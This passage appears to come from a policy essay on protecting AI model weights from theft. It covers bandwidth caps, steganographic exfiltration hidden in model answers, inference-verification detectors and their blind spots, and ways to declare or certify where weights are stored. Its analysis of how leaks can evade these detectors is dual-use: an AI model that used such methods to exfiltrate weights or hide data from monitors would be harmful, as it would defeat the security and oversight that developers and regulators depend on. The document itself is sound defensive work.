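The size of a weight file also helps the defender. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. The table shows how long a theft would take if the file used the whole connection.

| Outgoing speed | Full model, 2 terabytes | Four-bit version, 500 gigabytes |
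|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 25 kilobits a second | 20 years | 5 years |

The last row roughly matches RAND's figure of 5% a year for this model, and it is slower than a late-1990s dial-up modem. RAND recommends setting limits on the assumption that a thief will take the smaller, four-bit version. By that standard, its own level 5 cap of 50 gigabytes a month looks loose, since the four-bit version could leave in ten months. At that level, RAND relies on several people reviewing everything that leaves.

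The limit on outgoing data has to cover a whole site, not just each server. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server could send 1 megabit a second, the attacker would again need only 27 minutes.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind and that it required two people to authorise access to weights. The measures it described were meant to stop non-state attackers.

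Strict limits on outgoing data are easy to apply to a reserve store, which has no customers, but much harder to apply to a site that serves the public. If each user receives 200 characters of plain text a second, a connection of 1 megabit a second can serve only 625 people at once. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the site, which would write the full text for the user.

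Another approach is to check that the outgoing text is genuine. A thief who controls a serving machine can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by slightly changing the choice of words. Rinberg and colleagues rerun the model on a separate machine with the same random numbers and look for words it was unlikely to choose. In tests on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, this limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic in the best case. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a busy site would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

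*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves the alarm so that an operator can check after every answer without accumulating false alarms. It still misses some thieves who leak only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word fragment). At 0.03 bits per token, stealing the four-bit version would take about 130 trillion tokens, which is more than three and a half years of output for a service that produces 100 billion a day. But stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500 tokens, so a thief who already had an encrypted drive could get its key from a few long answers.

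Limiting the network connection does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. The stricter security levels therefore also ban personal devices, and inspectors would need to check physical access as well as the network.

### Address, custodian or certificate

A developer might run its model at four large campuses and keep one reserve copy in an ordinary office building. A register of chips would already list the campuses, so declaring that they hold weights would reveal little. The office is the only location the developer might be able to keep secret.

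If the developer declared the office's address in confidence, inspectors could arrive without warning, check the locks and compute the weights' fingerprint. A leak would expose the store to burglars and people trying to recruit its staff. This exposure would be less permanent than if a campus's address leaked, because the developer could move the drive overnight. But it would need a suitable place to move it to, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that securing facilities would probably take years. The overseer could not usefully watch the declared address by satellite or learn anything from it about other copies.

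The developer could instead declare only a custodian and a security level. The overseer would then know whom to question and what protection to expect. Some developers disclose less than that now, since not all have made public security commitments. But the overseer would be relying on the developer's word. RAND says its security levels are informational and not a compliance regime, so two companies could both claim level 4 and mean different things. Publishing the custodian's name would also expose that person to bribery or blackmail, both of which are on RAND's list of attacks. The declaration could name an office, and the national regulator could keep the names of the office's staff.

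An independent assessor could check the developer's claim without revealing the address. The assessor would issue a certificate giving the fingerprint of the weights, the security level, the number of copies seen and the date. The overseer could pick certificates at random and send a second assessor to repeat the checks. No assessor should cover many developers, because its travel records would then show where many developers store their weights.

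Certification has its own difficulties. IAPS found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is the nearest thing so far, but it leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. RAND's level 4 forbids third parties any access to the protected setup, which would keep the assessor out. Thiergart and colleagues would allow an assessor without clearance to visit if a cleared employee stayed with them at all times. A rival government would also have to trust the assessor, so both sides would need to approve the choice.

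Better hardware might eventually make certificates more informative. RAND describes sealed devices that could run a model but never release its weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that keeping weights in such hardware could support commitments between several countries. If a model existed only inside these devices, an assessor could count the copies by counting the devices. The developer would still have to show that it had erased the ordinary files used to load them.

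For a reserve store, certification looks like the best of these arrangements, because it gives the overseer almost everything it can use, and a leaked certificate does not reveal the store's location. The case for declaring an address is stronger when an agreement requires a state to delete a model. Inspectors would then have to watch the deletion in person, and the owner would have no further reason to hide a store that was about to be emptied.
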